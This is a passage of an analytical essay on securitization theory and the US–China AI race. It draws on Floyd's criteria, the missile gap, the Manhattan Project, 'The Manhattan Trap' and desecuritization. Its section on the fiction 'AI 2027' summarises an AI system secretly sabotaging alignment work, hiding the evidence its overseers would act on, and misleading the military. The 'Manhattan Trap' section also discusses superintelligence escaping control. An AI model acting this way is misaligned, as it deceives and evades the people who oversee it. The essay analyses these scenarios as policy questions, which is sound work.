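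Corry, who introduced the idea of riskification, and Hobson warn against treating distant risks as immediate threats. Almost anything could contribute to a future catastrophe, so emergency measures against risk have no obvious limit. Their most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis." Bostrom considered the possibility that some future invention would let small groups destroy civilization, and that only surveillance of nearly everyone could prevent it.

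Hobson and Corry identify a danger but don't show how likely it is, and the danger depends greatly on the measure taken. Inspecting the largest data centres would affect a few companies and governments, whereas the surveillance Bostrom discussed would reach into every home. But someone would still have to appoint the inspectors and decide what happens when a country refuses to let them in. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would probably hold that power.

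## Does it matter whether the rival is really close?

Realists, the scholars of international relations who think states respond mainly to each other's power, object that the Copenhagen School can overlook real threats by focusing on how leaders describe them. In May 1940, two days after German troops reached the English Channel, the British Parliament passed a law in a single day that put people and property at the government's disposal. An analyst who studied only the ministers' words would miss the main reason for the law, which was the German army. Similarly, if China were a few months from an AI system that could disarm the United States, the danger could justify emergency action however the president described it.

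The School answers that an issue becomes a security issue only when somebody defines it as one, as E-International Relations explains, so people still have to choose how to treat a real threat. In June 1940, French ministers facing the same German army still had a political choice to make. Prime Minister Paul Reynaud wanted to continue the war from abroad, while Philippe Pétain, who replaced him, wanted an armistice. But the School's answer is little help to voters who have to decide whether to believe a warning, because the theory describes true and false warnings in the same way.

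### Floyd's criteria

In her theory of just securitization, Rita Floyd adapts the just war tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible. She holds that "only real threats can justify" the rule-breaking that securitization involves, but agrees with the Copenhagen School that securitizing a real threat is still a political choice.

The *Symposium introduction* lists five criteria for starting a securitization and three for carrying it out. To apply them to the race claim, suppose a president suspends a legal duty to test AI models before release, arguing that China will otherwise gain the power to dictate to the United States.

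| Criterion | What Floyd requires | Does the president meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | An objective and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals | Cannot be judged |
| Just referent | A referent object that serves basic human needs and, if it is a political or social order, respects the needs of outsiders | Yes for self-government, no for dominance |
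| Right intention | A sincere aim of protecting the referent object that the speaker names | Cannot be judged |
| Proportionality (of starting) | More expected good than expected harm | Cannot be judged |
| Chances of success | A reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives offer | Not on present evidence |
| Proportionality (of the measures) | Appropriate measures that aim only at the threat in question | No |
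| Necessity | Effective measures that aim at the least overall harm, and harm the referent object less than abandoning securitization would | Not on present evidence |
| Discrimination | Respect for a limited number of relevant human rights | Probably |

Just reason matters most, because no other criterion can be satisfied without it. According to Rataj's thesis on the theory, when a threat comes from another actor, Floyd examines that actor's intentions and capabilities and compares what it says with what it does. Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control, while a Chinese state-sponsored group has used an American model for espionage, but neither fact shows what China would do with a decisive lead. It is also unknown whether AI could give any state a decisive advantage.

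The second criterion depends on what the president wants to protect. American self-government plausibly qualifies, but Trump's 2025 orders and action plan referred to "dominance", which is a position above other countries rather than a political order that meets anyone's needs. Sincerity varies between speakers, and a lobbyist who mentions China only because it changes minds would fail on sincerity even if China really is close.

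The president does worst on the choice of measure. Export controls, better protection of model weights and faster tests are all less harmful ways to preserve a lead, and nobody has shown that they would work less well than abandoning tests. A general suspension of tests would also cover homework chatbots, which have nothing to do with the threat. A narrower measure, such as letting the armed forces use one defensive system before its tests were complete, might meet all three criteria for conduct. Whether the expected good outweighs the harm depends on how long the tests take and how much a month's delay would matter, both of which are disputed.

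Three further criteria cover the end of securitization. It must stop immediately if it was unjust, and otherwise once the threat has been neutralized. Ideally, a public declaration marks the end, and measures should follow to prevent a relapse. If the president's order was unjust, the tests would have to resume at once.

Even a president who met every criterion would only be permitted to act, not obliged to. In the later chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that securitization becomes a duty only after less harmful options have been tried and failed. The exception is when it is already too late to try them, such as when a state is under attack by ballistic missiles. People who say the AI race leaves no time for ordinary policy are in effect asking for this exception.

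Floyd accepts that possibly no real securitization has ever met her criteria, so failing them does not make the race claim unusually bad. The criminologist Ian Loader, a contributor to the symposium, adds that securitization happens amid excitement and anxiety, and that officials often deny they are doing it, so they are unlikely to work through a list of criteria. Another contributor, Paul Roe, points out that a legislature can deliberate slowly and still approve harmful measures. Floyd replies that this is not securitization unless someone has also made a claim about a threat. Her criteria therefore do not apply to a state that weakens its AI law by ordinary vote to help local business.

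### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far China trailed the American frontier in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to nine months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A later Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this suggests that the gap has narrowed.

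As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculating the gap in months requires some judgement because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose a Chinese model released in July scores higher than an American model from January but lower than one from March. The gap is six months counting from the January model and four months counting from the March one. Fitting a smooth line through each country's results gives a figure in between.

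Other estimates are percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at about 3% and called that the lowest on record. But Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026), so these sources must be measuring different things. Small percentages can also be misleading. A model that answers 97 of 100 questions correctly is only three points ahead of one that answers 94, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

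The size of the gap also depends on the task. In July, analysts thought Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow the gap to "weeks" (Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Days later, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The cyberattack result is more relevant to a claim about survival, because a state could use those abilities to attack another.

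The United States has a much clearer advantage in computing. In early 2025, Abiri estimated that its lead was tenfold. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American companies still had plentiful Nvidia chips in 2026, while Chinese developers relied more on efficiency. Yet such a large advantage in hardware has produced a lead of only months.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain why the gap has narrowed. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw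 it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. None of them is neutral, and the dispute remains unresolved. By late November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

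This dispute matters for any proposal to slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those developers get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If China were seven months behind and kept its present pace, it would catch up after a seven-month American pause. If it progressed at half that pace without new American models to learn from, it would need 14 months. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead may therefore be too strict.

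### The missile gap

American officials have badly overestimated a rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. Politicians compared such figures with American plans and warned of a "missile gap". Early in 1961, Time's *Defense* reported that the Soviet Union had some 50 ICBMs ready, while the United States had ten.

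In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 operational launchers. Even this was too high, because the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. By the middle of 1961, the United States had 42 ICBMs and 80 Polaris missiles for submarines, so the gap was in America's favour.

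The agencies made this mistake because they knew very little about Soviet missile production. In a draft note from February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent wrote that analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but felt they had no choice because the ICBM was such a serious threat. They also reasoned, correctly, that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not prove there were none, so finding nothing did little to reduce the estimate.

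Institutional interests pushed the numbers in the same direction. Bird and Bird observe in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the most exaggerated estimates came from the service likely to benefit from them. In one 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, later said in an interview (WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*) that the Air Force had misread the data but had not meant to mislead anyone.

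Meanwhile, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, according to Bird and Bird. In 1961, President Kennedy added ten Polaris submarines and 150 Minuteman missiles to earlier plans (Time's *Defense*). That September, as the agencies were correcting their estimates, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended expanding the force of ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 to 1,887 by 1967. In his 1967 speech on mutual deterrence, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers.

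The false alarm explains only part of the expansion. McNamara wanted enough missiles to survive a Soviet attack and strike back, and he rejected proposals from the armed services that would have brought the total to 3,569. He also warned that seeking the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike would risk provoking an arms race. But once the weapons programmes were under way, the discovery that the gap did not exist did not stop them, just as the Manhattan Project had continued after Germany failed to build a bomb.

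The Soviet Union later expanded its own force. It had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers in October 1963, according to an estimate published by the State Department. The American expansion probably gave Soviet leaders another reason to build, but they were already working on new missiles and might have deployed them anyway.

One famous overestimate does not show that warnings are usually exaggerated. The CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in 1953, but they tested one in 1949. AI capabilities are easier to check than missile numbers were, because anyone can test a released model. But a secret military system would present Kent's problem again, and claims about national survival are most likely to involve such systems.

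### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing would be self-defeating even if the rival really is close. They identify two assumptions behind the case for a race to superintelligence and accept both for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it first a decisive military advantage. That would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a system able to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this advantage and act rationally to ensure their own survival.

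The first danger that follows is war, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before an American project could disarm it. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this:

- The rival might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to beat it.
- The project might stay secret. But it would need enormous data centres, and spies obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project.
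- The rival might hold off because it expected to win. But this requires a very close race, which would leave no spare time for safety work.

The second danger is losing control of the system. A superintelligence that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The sudden leap that would make it decisive would also leave researchers very little time to learn how to control it. Competition would encourage them to put less effort into this.

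The third danger is to democracy at home. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A rushed and secret project would also give the public and Congress little chance to limit what the people controlling it could do.

A rational government might still race if it did not trust its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the superintelligence. But if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

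Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Their example uses the following payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's own table, read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. The accompanying text requires the order shown here.)

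If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why they think inspections that are far from perfect could still prevent a race.

That result depends heavily on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control, and who trusts the American government with it, would value winning much more. If winning alone were worth 9.5 and a two-sided race were worth 5 to each state, a state would need to be about 91% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely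 a loss of control is, so they cannot rule out these higher values.

A critic could also reject the assumption of a sudden leap. The three dangers would then shrink, but so would the reason to race, because a country that came second could catch up. The objection therefore does not help people who make race claims. It does show that the size of the gap cannot settle the matter by itself, since a seven-month lead could be decisive if capabilities jump suddenly but might mean little if they spread gradually.

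The assumption that governments are well informed is also doubtful. Trump at first called fears of AI a "hoax", and a leader who does not believe in the danger will not be deterred by it. Even a rival that recognizes the danger might not attack, for fear of American retaliation.

The argument is probably weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and say that arms control works best under these conditions. By 2026, however, the most advanced American systems were coming from companies that sold AI to the public, and AI was already helping to build its successors. Inspectors could still find the largest data centres, but they would have more trouble telling whether a company was training a better commercial model or a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge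 that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

### A race that talk could start

In the 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. They argued that it could create a climate of fear that makes it harder to discuss safety carefully, and could also set off a real race.

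The trust dilemma shows how this could happen. Suppose each government thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will hold back, which is enough, under the payoffs in the table, for both to hold back. If a president then announces that China is racing and that America must win, Americans who believe it may lower their estimate to 5%. Chinese leaders may lower theirs too, because they have just heard that America intends to race. Both sides would then prefer to race, even if the president was wrong about China. In a prisoner's dilemma the speech would make no difference, because both governments would race anyway. People who say the race is inevitable are therefore assuming either that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or that the two governments already trust each other too little to hold back.

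This mechanism is plausible, but Chinese military writings offer little evidence that American speeches, as opposed to American technology and plans, have set it off.

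## How would the claim work inside a joint AI project with vetoes?

A president who says that China is racing speaks to millions of people, many of whom can dispute the claim. In a joint AI project with vetoes, the same warning would be heard in a closed meeting of partners who could each stop the work. Suppose several governments or companies were building advanced AI together, and any member could block the next step, such as a larger training run, until a safety review was complete. One member reports that an outside rival is about to make a breakthrough and asks the others to waive their vetoes.

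No such project exists, so any account of how its members would respond is inference. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a similar project but assumes the US government would run it alone. It recommends that the project keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and stay able to turn away from rapid development if it is not. A member who asked for a waiver would be asking the others to give up some of that flexibility.

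The request already has two parts of a securitizing move. Saying that a rival is "about to break through" sets a deadline, and waiving the vetoes suspends a rule that binds the members. The speaker would still have to explain why the rival's success would threaten anyone's survival.

### A handful of listeners

In Balzacq's terms, this audience gives formal support, and the public's moral support hardly matters because the public doesn't know about the request. The settings that Salter keeps apart could also be combined in one room, with a minister, a general and an engineer each expecting a different kind of argument. In principle, the claim is harder to win here than in a legislature, because the member who wants a waiver has to persuade every veto-holder rather than a majority.

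The evidence may be secret even from the people who have to judge it. If the warning came from a spy inside the rival's laboratory, the member who employs the spy might share only a summary. The others could not test the rival's system themselves, so they would have to decide whether to trust that member. A government could ask its own intelligence service for a second opinion, but a company usually has none. Hatz cites the researchers Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts to control nuclear weapons and warned that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside an organization and the trust that cooperation requires.

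The project's members are also both speakers and listeners. Unlike ordinary voters, who cannot declare an emergency, any member could ask for a waiver one month and have to judge someone else's request the next. They have reason to be lenient, because they may want the favour returned, but also to be strict, because they will have to live with the precedent. They have all staked money and reputation on the project, so they may want to believe an argument for going faster. People outside the project would suffer if the system failed, but they have no veto.

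Refusing to lift a veto could be riskier for a member than voting against a bill. Each senator who rejected the moratorium on state AI laws had 98 colleagues on the same side. A lone veto-holder would take all the blame if the rival won, but would only share the blame if a waiver ended badly. The other members might also suspect the holdout of sympathizing with the rival or wanting to slow its own partners down. Some members would probably lift their vetoes without believing the report, so silence is an unreliable sign of acceptance.

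### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that completing the review would raise the rival's chance of arriving first by 10 percentage points, and that the members count a rival's victory as a loss of 40. Skipping the review would add 5 points to the chance that the project's own system causes a catastrophe, which they count as a loss of 100. Completing the review then adds an expected loss of 0.10 × 40 = 4, and skipping it adds 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the members would keep the review.

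| What a member believes | Expected loss from the review | Expected loss from skipping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review adds 10 points to the rival's chance | 4 | 5 | Keep the review |
| The review adds 20 points | 8 | 5 | Skip it |
| The review adds 10 points, and the rival is the only threat to survival | 4 | 0 | Skip it |

The choice changes at 12.5 points, because 0.125 × 40 = 5. A speaker therefore only has to move a member's estimate from 10 to 13, and intelligence about a secret foreign project will rarely be good enough to tell those two figures apart. The speaker could also leave the probability alone and make the rival's victory sound worse. A member who counted it as a loss of more than 50 would skip the review even at 10 points.

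Treating the rival as the only threat to survival does more damage than either exaggeration, because it removes the 5 from the comparison and makes any delay look intolerable. Better intelligence can correct a member who wrongly believes in 20 points, but it cannot help one who has stopped counting the catastrophe. Even if the review added only one point to the rival's chance, that member would see a loss of 0.4 and no gain to offset it.

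A review harms the project's position in the race only if the delay could change who finishes first, so news that the rival is close does not by itself strengthen the case against it. If the rival will finish next week and the project needs another three months, a one-month review will not change the result, and a very alarming report might therefore be a reason to keep the review. The review is also unlikely to change the result if the rival is years away. A careful listener would ask how many weeks the review takes and whether the project could lose the race because of them.

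Suppose five members put the increase at 8, 10, 14, 16 and 20 points. A majority would skip the review, since three of the estimates are above 12.5, but with vetoes the two members with the lowest estimates can keep it. The veto guards against a mistake by one excitable member. It offers much less protection if all five took their estimates from the same intelligence report, because an error in the report would raise every figure. And if 20 points is the right answer, keeping the review leaves the project 3 points worse off on average.

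The arithmetic assumes that everyone agrees on the losses, but partners from different countries might not. A government that expected to lose its independence if the rival won would assign a greater loss to that outcome than a company that expected to lose customers. Members could then read the same report, believe it equally and still disagree about the waiver.

### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

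The Manhattan Project is a well-documented case of experts working in secret because they feared a rival. Leading scientists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Yet by late 1942 the Germans thought such a project would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme like the American one.

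The Allies learned this through the Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the armies into Europe looking for German nuclear work. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, documents in Strasbourg convinced the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no atomic weapon and was far behind even in reactor research.

In June 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements "to the last day of the European war". Either nobody had told them about Goudsmit's conclusion or they did not trust it, and their fear continued for about six months after he reached it. Secrecy makes this sort of delay likely. Members of a joint AI project could be in the same position if one partner learned that the rival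 had failed and saw no advantage in telling the others.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, joined the project to stop Hitler from using a bomb unopposed. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him saying that he had doubted for some time whether his work was justified, but kept going because the Germans might find "a shortcut". When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail.

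*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 memoir, lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying on the bomb project. Most often they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others thought the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. He was recalling conversations from decades earlier and had himself chosen to leave, so he may have judged the majority harshly. But none of the reasons he lists depended on Germany, which helps to explain why Germany's failure to build a bomb changed so little.

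Rotblat's departure also shows how dissent can look like treason. After he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the intelligence chief admitted that it was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. The one scientist who left because the rival had disappeared therefore could not explain his reasons to colleagues who might have agreed with him.

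The Chicago scientists tried to reopen the question after Germany surrendered. Franck and colleagues advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning and proposed to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island. They hoped this would make an international agreement possible. They also argued that even if an arms race was inevitable, the prospect of a rival was a reason for restraint. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The United States needed five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, so they thought it should not set off the race early by revealing that the weapon worked.

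They were too late to influence the first decision. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had concluded on June 1 that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton's briefing to the Chicago staff the next day prompted the report (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). Compton also sat on the committee's scientific panel, which then saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and claimed no special competence in political or military problems (Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*).

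A military censor also altered the Franck Report. The report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor softened this to a remark about considerations of military tactics. The censor then inked out a sentence just after the passage naming fear of Germany as the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly.

On July 17, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*. In it, Szilard (1945) wrote that with Germany's defeat "this danger is averted", and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused them. By then General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had written to Winston Churchill's science adviser for advice on combating Szilard, whom the FBI was already following (Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*). Somebody later sorted the signers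 into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used these lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it.

The project's leaders had other reasons to continue. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a first-strike weapon to use against Japan. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves (1945) explained the purpose of the work to the secretary of war in April. He wrote that the bomb should end the war sooner and that continued American leadership would make the country safer, and he did not use the threat of a German bomb to justify the work. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner as early as March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue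 the Soviets.

This history suggests that if members waive a review because of a rival, they cannot count on getting it back when the rival fails. By then the project may have a new purpose and a staff who want to finish. We cannot learn from the case how veto-holders would behave, because the scientists had no vetoes and could only petition or leave. A vote might not have changed the outcome, since the scientific panel, which did get a hearing, favoured using the bomb. The dispute was also over whether to continue the work and use the bomb, not whether to skip a safety test.

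The one real veto came from the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, under which the United States and Britain could not use the bomb against another country without each other's consent. Britain consented on July 4, 1945. Britain was also at war with Japan, so we can learn little from this case about how a partner with serious doubts would act, but the veto clearly did not guarantee a long argument.

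### The committee vote in "AI 2027"

A fictional committee is closer to the joint project in one respect, because its members can stop the work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes an American company, OpenBrain, whose most advanced system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging alignment work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

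The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project now depends on a system that may be working against it, and that trusting the system further carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They say a slowdown would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which seem extreme to them. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

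The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members changing their minds would reverse the result. If each member had held a veto over further use of Agent-4, the four opponents in the first ending could have stopped it. But the effect of a veto would depend heavily on its wording, because Agent-4 was already running. If members could veto any change to current practice, the four who voted against slowing down in the second ending could have kept it going.

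The opponents of a slowdown want conclusive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, but they do not ask for conclusive evidence that DeepCent would overtake OpenBrain or of what China would do next. In the numerical illustration, this amounts to treating the 5 as zero because it is uncertain while keeping the 4, which is also uncertain. The rival's position is easier to state, since "two months" sounds like a measurement and the case against Agent-4 is a collection of odd test results.

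The chief executive's compromise also helps the claim because it lets a member with doubts vote for more monitoring and feel that the warning has been heeded. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Côté finds that audiences often accept only part of a claim. That is less reassuring here than it usually sounds, because partial acceptance gives the people who want speed almost everything they asked for.

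Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues also describe how the audience was narrowed before the vote. Months earlier, new security clearance rules led OpenBrain to sideline or dismiss some staff who sympathized with AI safety, for fear that they would become whistleblowers. In the second ending, the committee slows down because of its members' own fears and intense public pressure, which exists only because somebody broke the secrecy. If the story is right about this, people outside a closed project can still affect the vote, provided they find out about it.

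The 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* is a device for dividing the plot, so it isn't evidence of what a real committee would do. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from the same starting point. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, so its arguments probably resemble those that informed people would use. The group says that slowing down is the better choice. In *AI 2040*, it later recommended that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries.

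Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, objects that forecasts like "AI 2027" create an "illusion of precision", which serves companies and defence contractors with an interest in exaggerating the threat. Lindsay also put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027 at approximately zero. That estimate looks much less safe now that AI systems are speeding up the building of their successors. The objection about precision still holds, since the committee's two-month gap in "AI 2027" is exact only because its writers chose it. They have since varied the gap in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), where OpenBrain has two strong American competitors just one month behind. The outside rival in a race claim could therefore be a company in the same country.

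Later in the race ending, DeepCent has fallen three months behind and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In November they are using their lead to justify continuing, although in October they had justified it by how close the rival was. Veto-holders could test for this kind of reasoning by asking the member who wants a waiver what news about the rival would make the request unnecessary.

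That test would fail if the members could not trust their information. By November, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-5, knows what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It later persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing. This part of the story is highly speculative. But a joint project would probably use its own AI to analyse intelligence about rivals, so the members would rely on the system under review for evidence about whether that review could wait.

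## Can the AI race be returned to normal politics?

Much of the AI race never left normal politics. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, Trump's orders mostly relied on ordinary powers, and few politicians said the nation would perish without its lead. Other parts of the race have moved further from normal politics. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing an export rule without formally repealing it, Trump put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, and people in Washington can end an argument by mentioning China before anyone has weighed the drawbacks. Returning the race to normal politics would require officials to defend such decisions as they would defend a farm subsidy, by saying what a lead over China is worth and what they would give up for it.

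### Why prefer less security?

In its 1998 book, the Copenhagen School calls desecuritization the better "long-range option". Wæver's reason, given in 1995, was that anyone who challenges a government that can declare a security problem faces an opponent who can change the rules at any time. Reformers get further if they keep their demands below the level the government would call a threat, or negotiate to raise that level. Wæver credits the German scholar Egbert Jahn with describing this as turning threats into challenges.

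Jef Huysmans of the Paris School found Wæver's preference for desecuritization managerial, because Wæver defended it as likely to be "more effective". Lene Hansen replies in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) that the Danish word *effektiv* can also mean enabling, which is a thin argument. Her better argument is that Wæver's goal was hardly managerial. He developed the idea as a self-described peace activist who wanted East European dissidents to be able to change their societies without provoking a crackdown.

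Claudia Aradau asks what kind of politics an issue returns to. Gad and Petersen place her among critics who suspect securitization theory of reproducing the existing liberal order. In the debate over sex trafficking, officials describe the women as victims or migrants, while Aradau would prefer to call them workers, which puts their situation in economic and political terms. Her question also applies to AI, because if talk of China faded and AI policy went back to ordinary lobbying, the companies with the largest lobbying budgets might gain the most.

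Others think securitization is sometimes right. Paul Roe argues that minorities in Central and Eastern Europe need security claims to exist as minorities at all, so asking them to drop those claims amounts to asking them to assimilate. Rita Floyd judges each securitization on its merits. Wæver partly agrees with her, accepting that on some occasions "responsibility will entail securitisation in order to block the worst". Gad and Petersen describe his preference for desecuritization as a default position an analyst adopts before studying the particular case. He and Floyd disagree about method, since she offers general criteria and he thinks no set of principles can settle the choice for the people who face it.

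Wæver's default preference for normal politics still matters in practice because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants emergency treatment. Floyd's criteria help decide whether they have met it.

### Four ways out

Desecuritization is awkward because nobody can do it by announcement. As Hansen points out, a leader who declares that something is no longer a threat is still talking about threats. The public declaration that Floyd recommends can cancel emergency powers, but it may do little to change how people see the former enemy.

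Hansen found four forms of desecuritization in the research literature:

- **Stabilization.** The rivals stop treating every dispute as a matter of survival, although the larger conflict continues. Cold War détente is the original example.
- **Replacement.** One threat leaves the security agenda as another joins it. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran became less of a security matter in the 2000s, while northern Iraq became more of one.
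- **Rearticulation.** The parties offer a political solution to the grievance behind the conflict. Denmark and Germany fought over their border in the 19th century, but a referendum in 1920 and later minority policies settled the matter so well that hardly anyone now argues about it.
- **Silencing.** An issue disappears from discussion, along with the people it affects. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid programmes treated male fighters as a danger to the peace and funded their return to civilian life. They classed female soldiers as camp followers or victims, and the women lost out on that help.

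Andreas Behnke, following the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, argues that a political community needs an enemy to define itself, so a new threat will always replace the old one. The Danish–German border is a good counterexample, because neither minority made a new security claim once the dispute was over. But this is only one case, and Germany had just lost a world war when it accepted the referendum.

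The forms can also overlap or change into one another. Hungary's treatment of ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries looked settled in the 1990s and 2000s. Then Hungary began granting them citizenship, and by early 2011 Slovakia was objecting to what it saw as nationalism. Observers may have mistaken the earlier stabilization for a solution.

### How détente worked and how it failed

Détente is the most useful precedent for the AI race because East and West remained rivals throughout. In the late 1980s Wæver wrote that their conflict was "not a conflict to be solved". He wanted to manage it so that more of the contact between the blocs became ordinary economic, social or political business.

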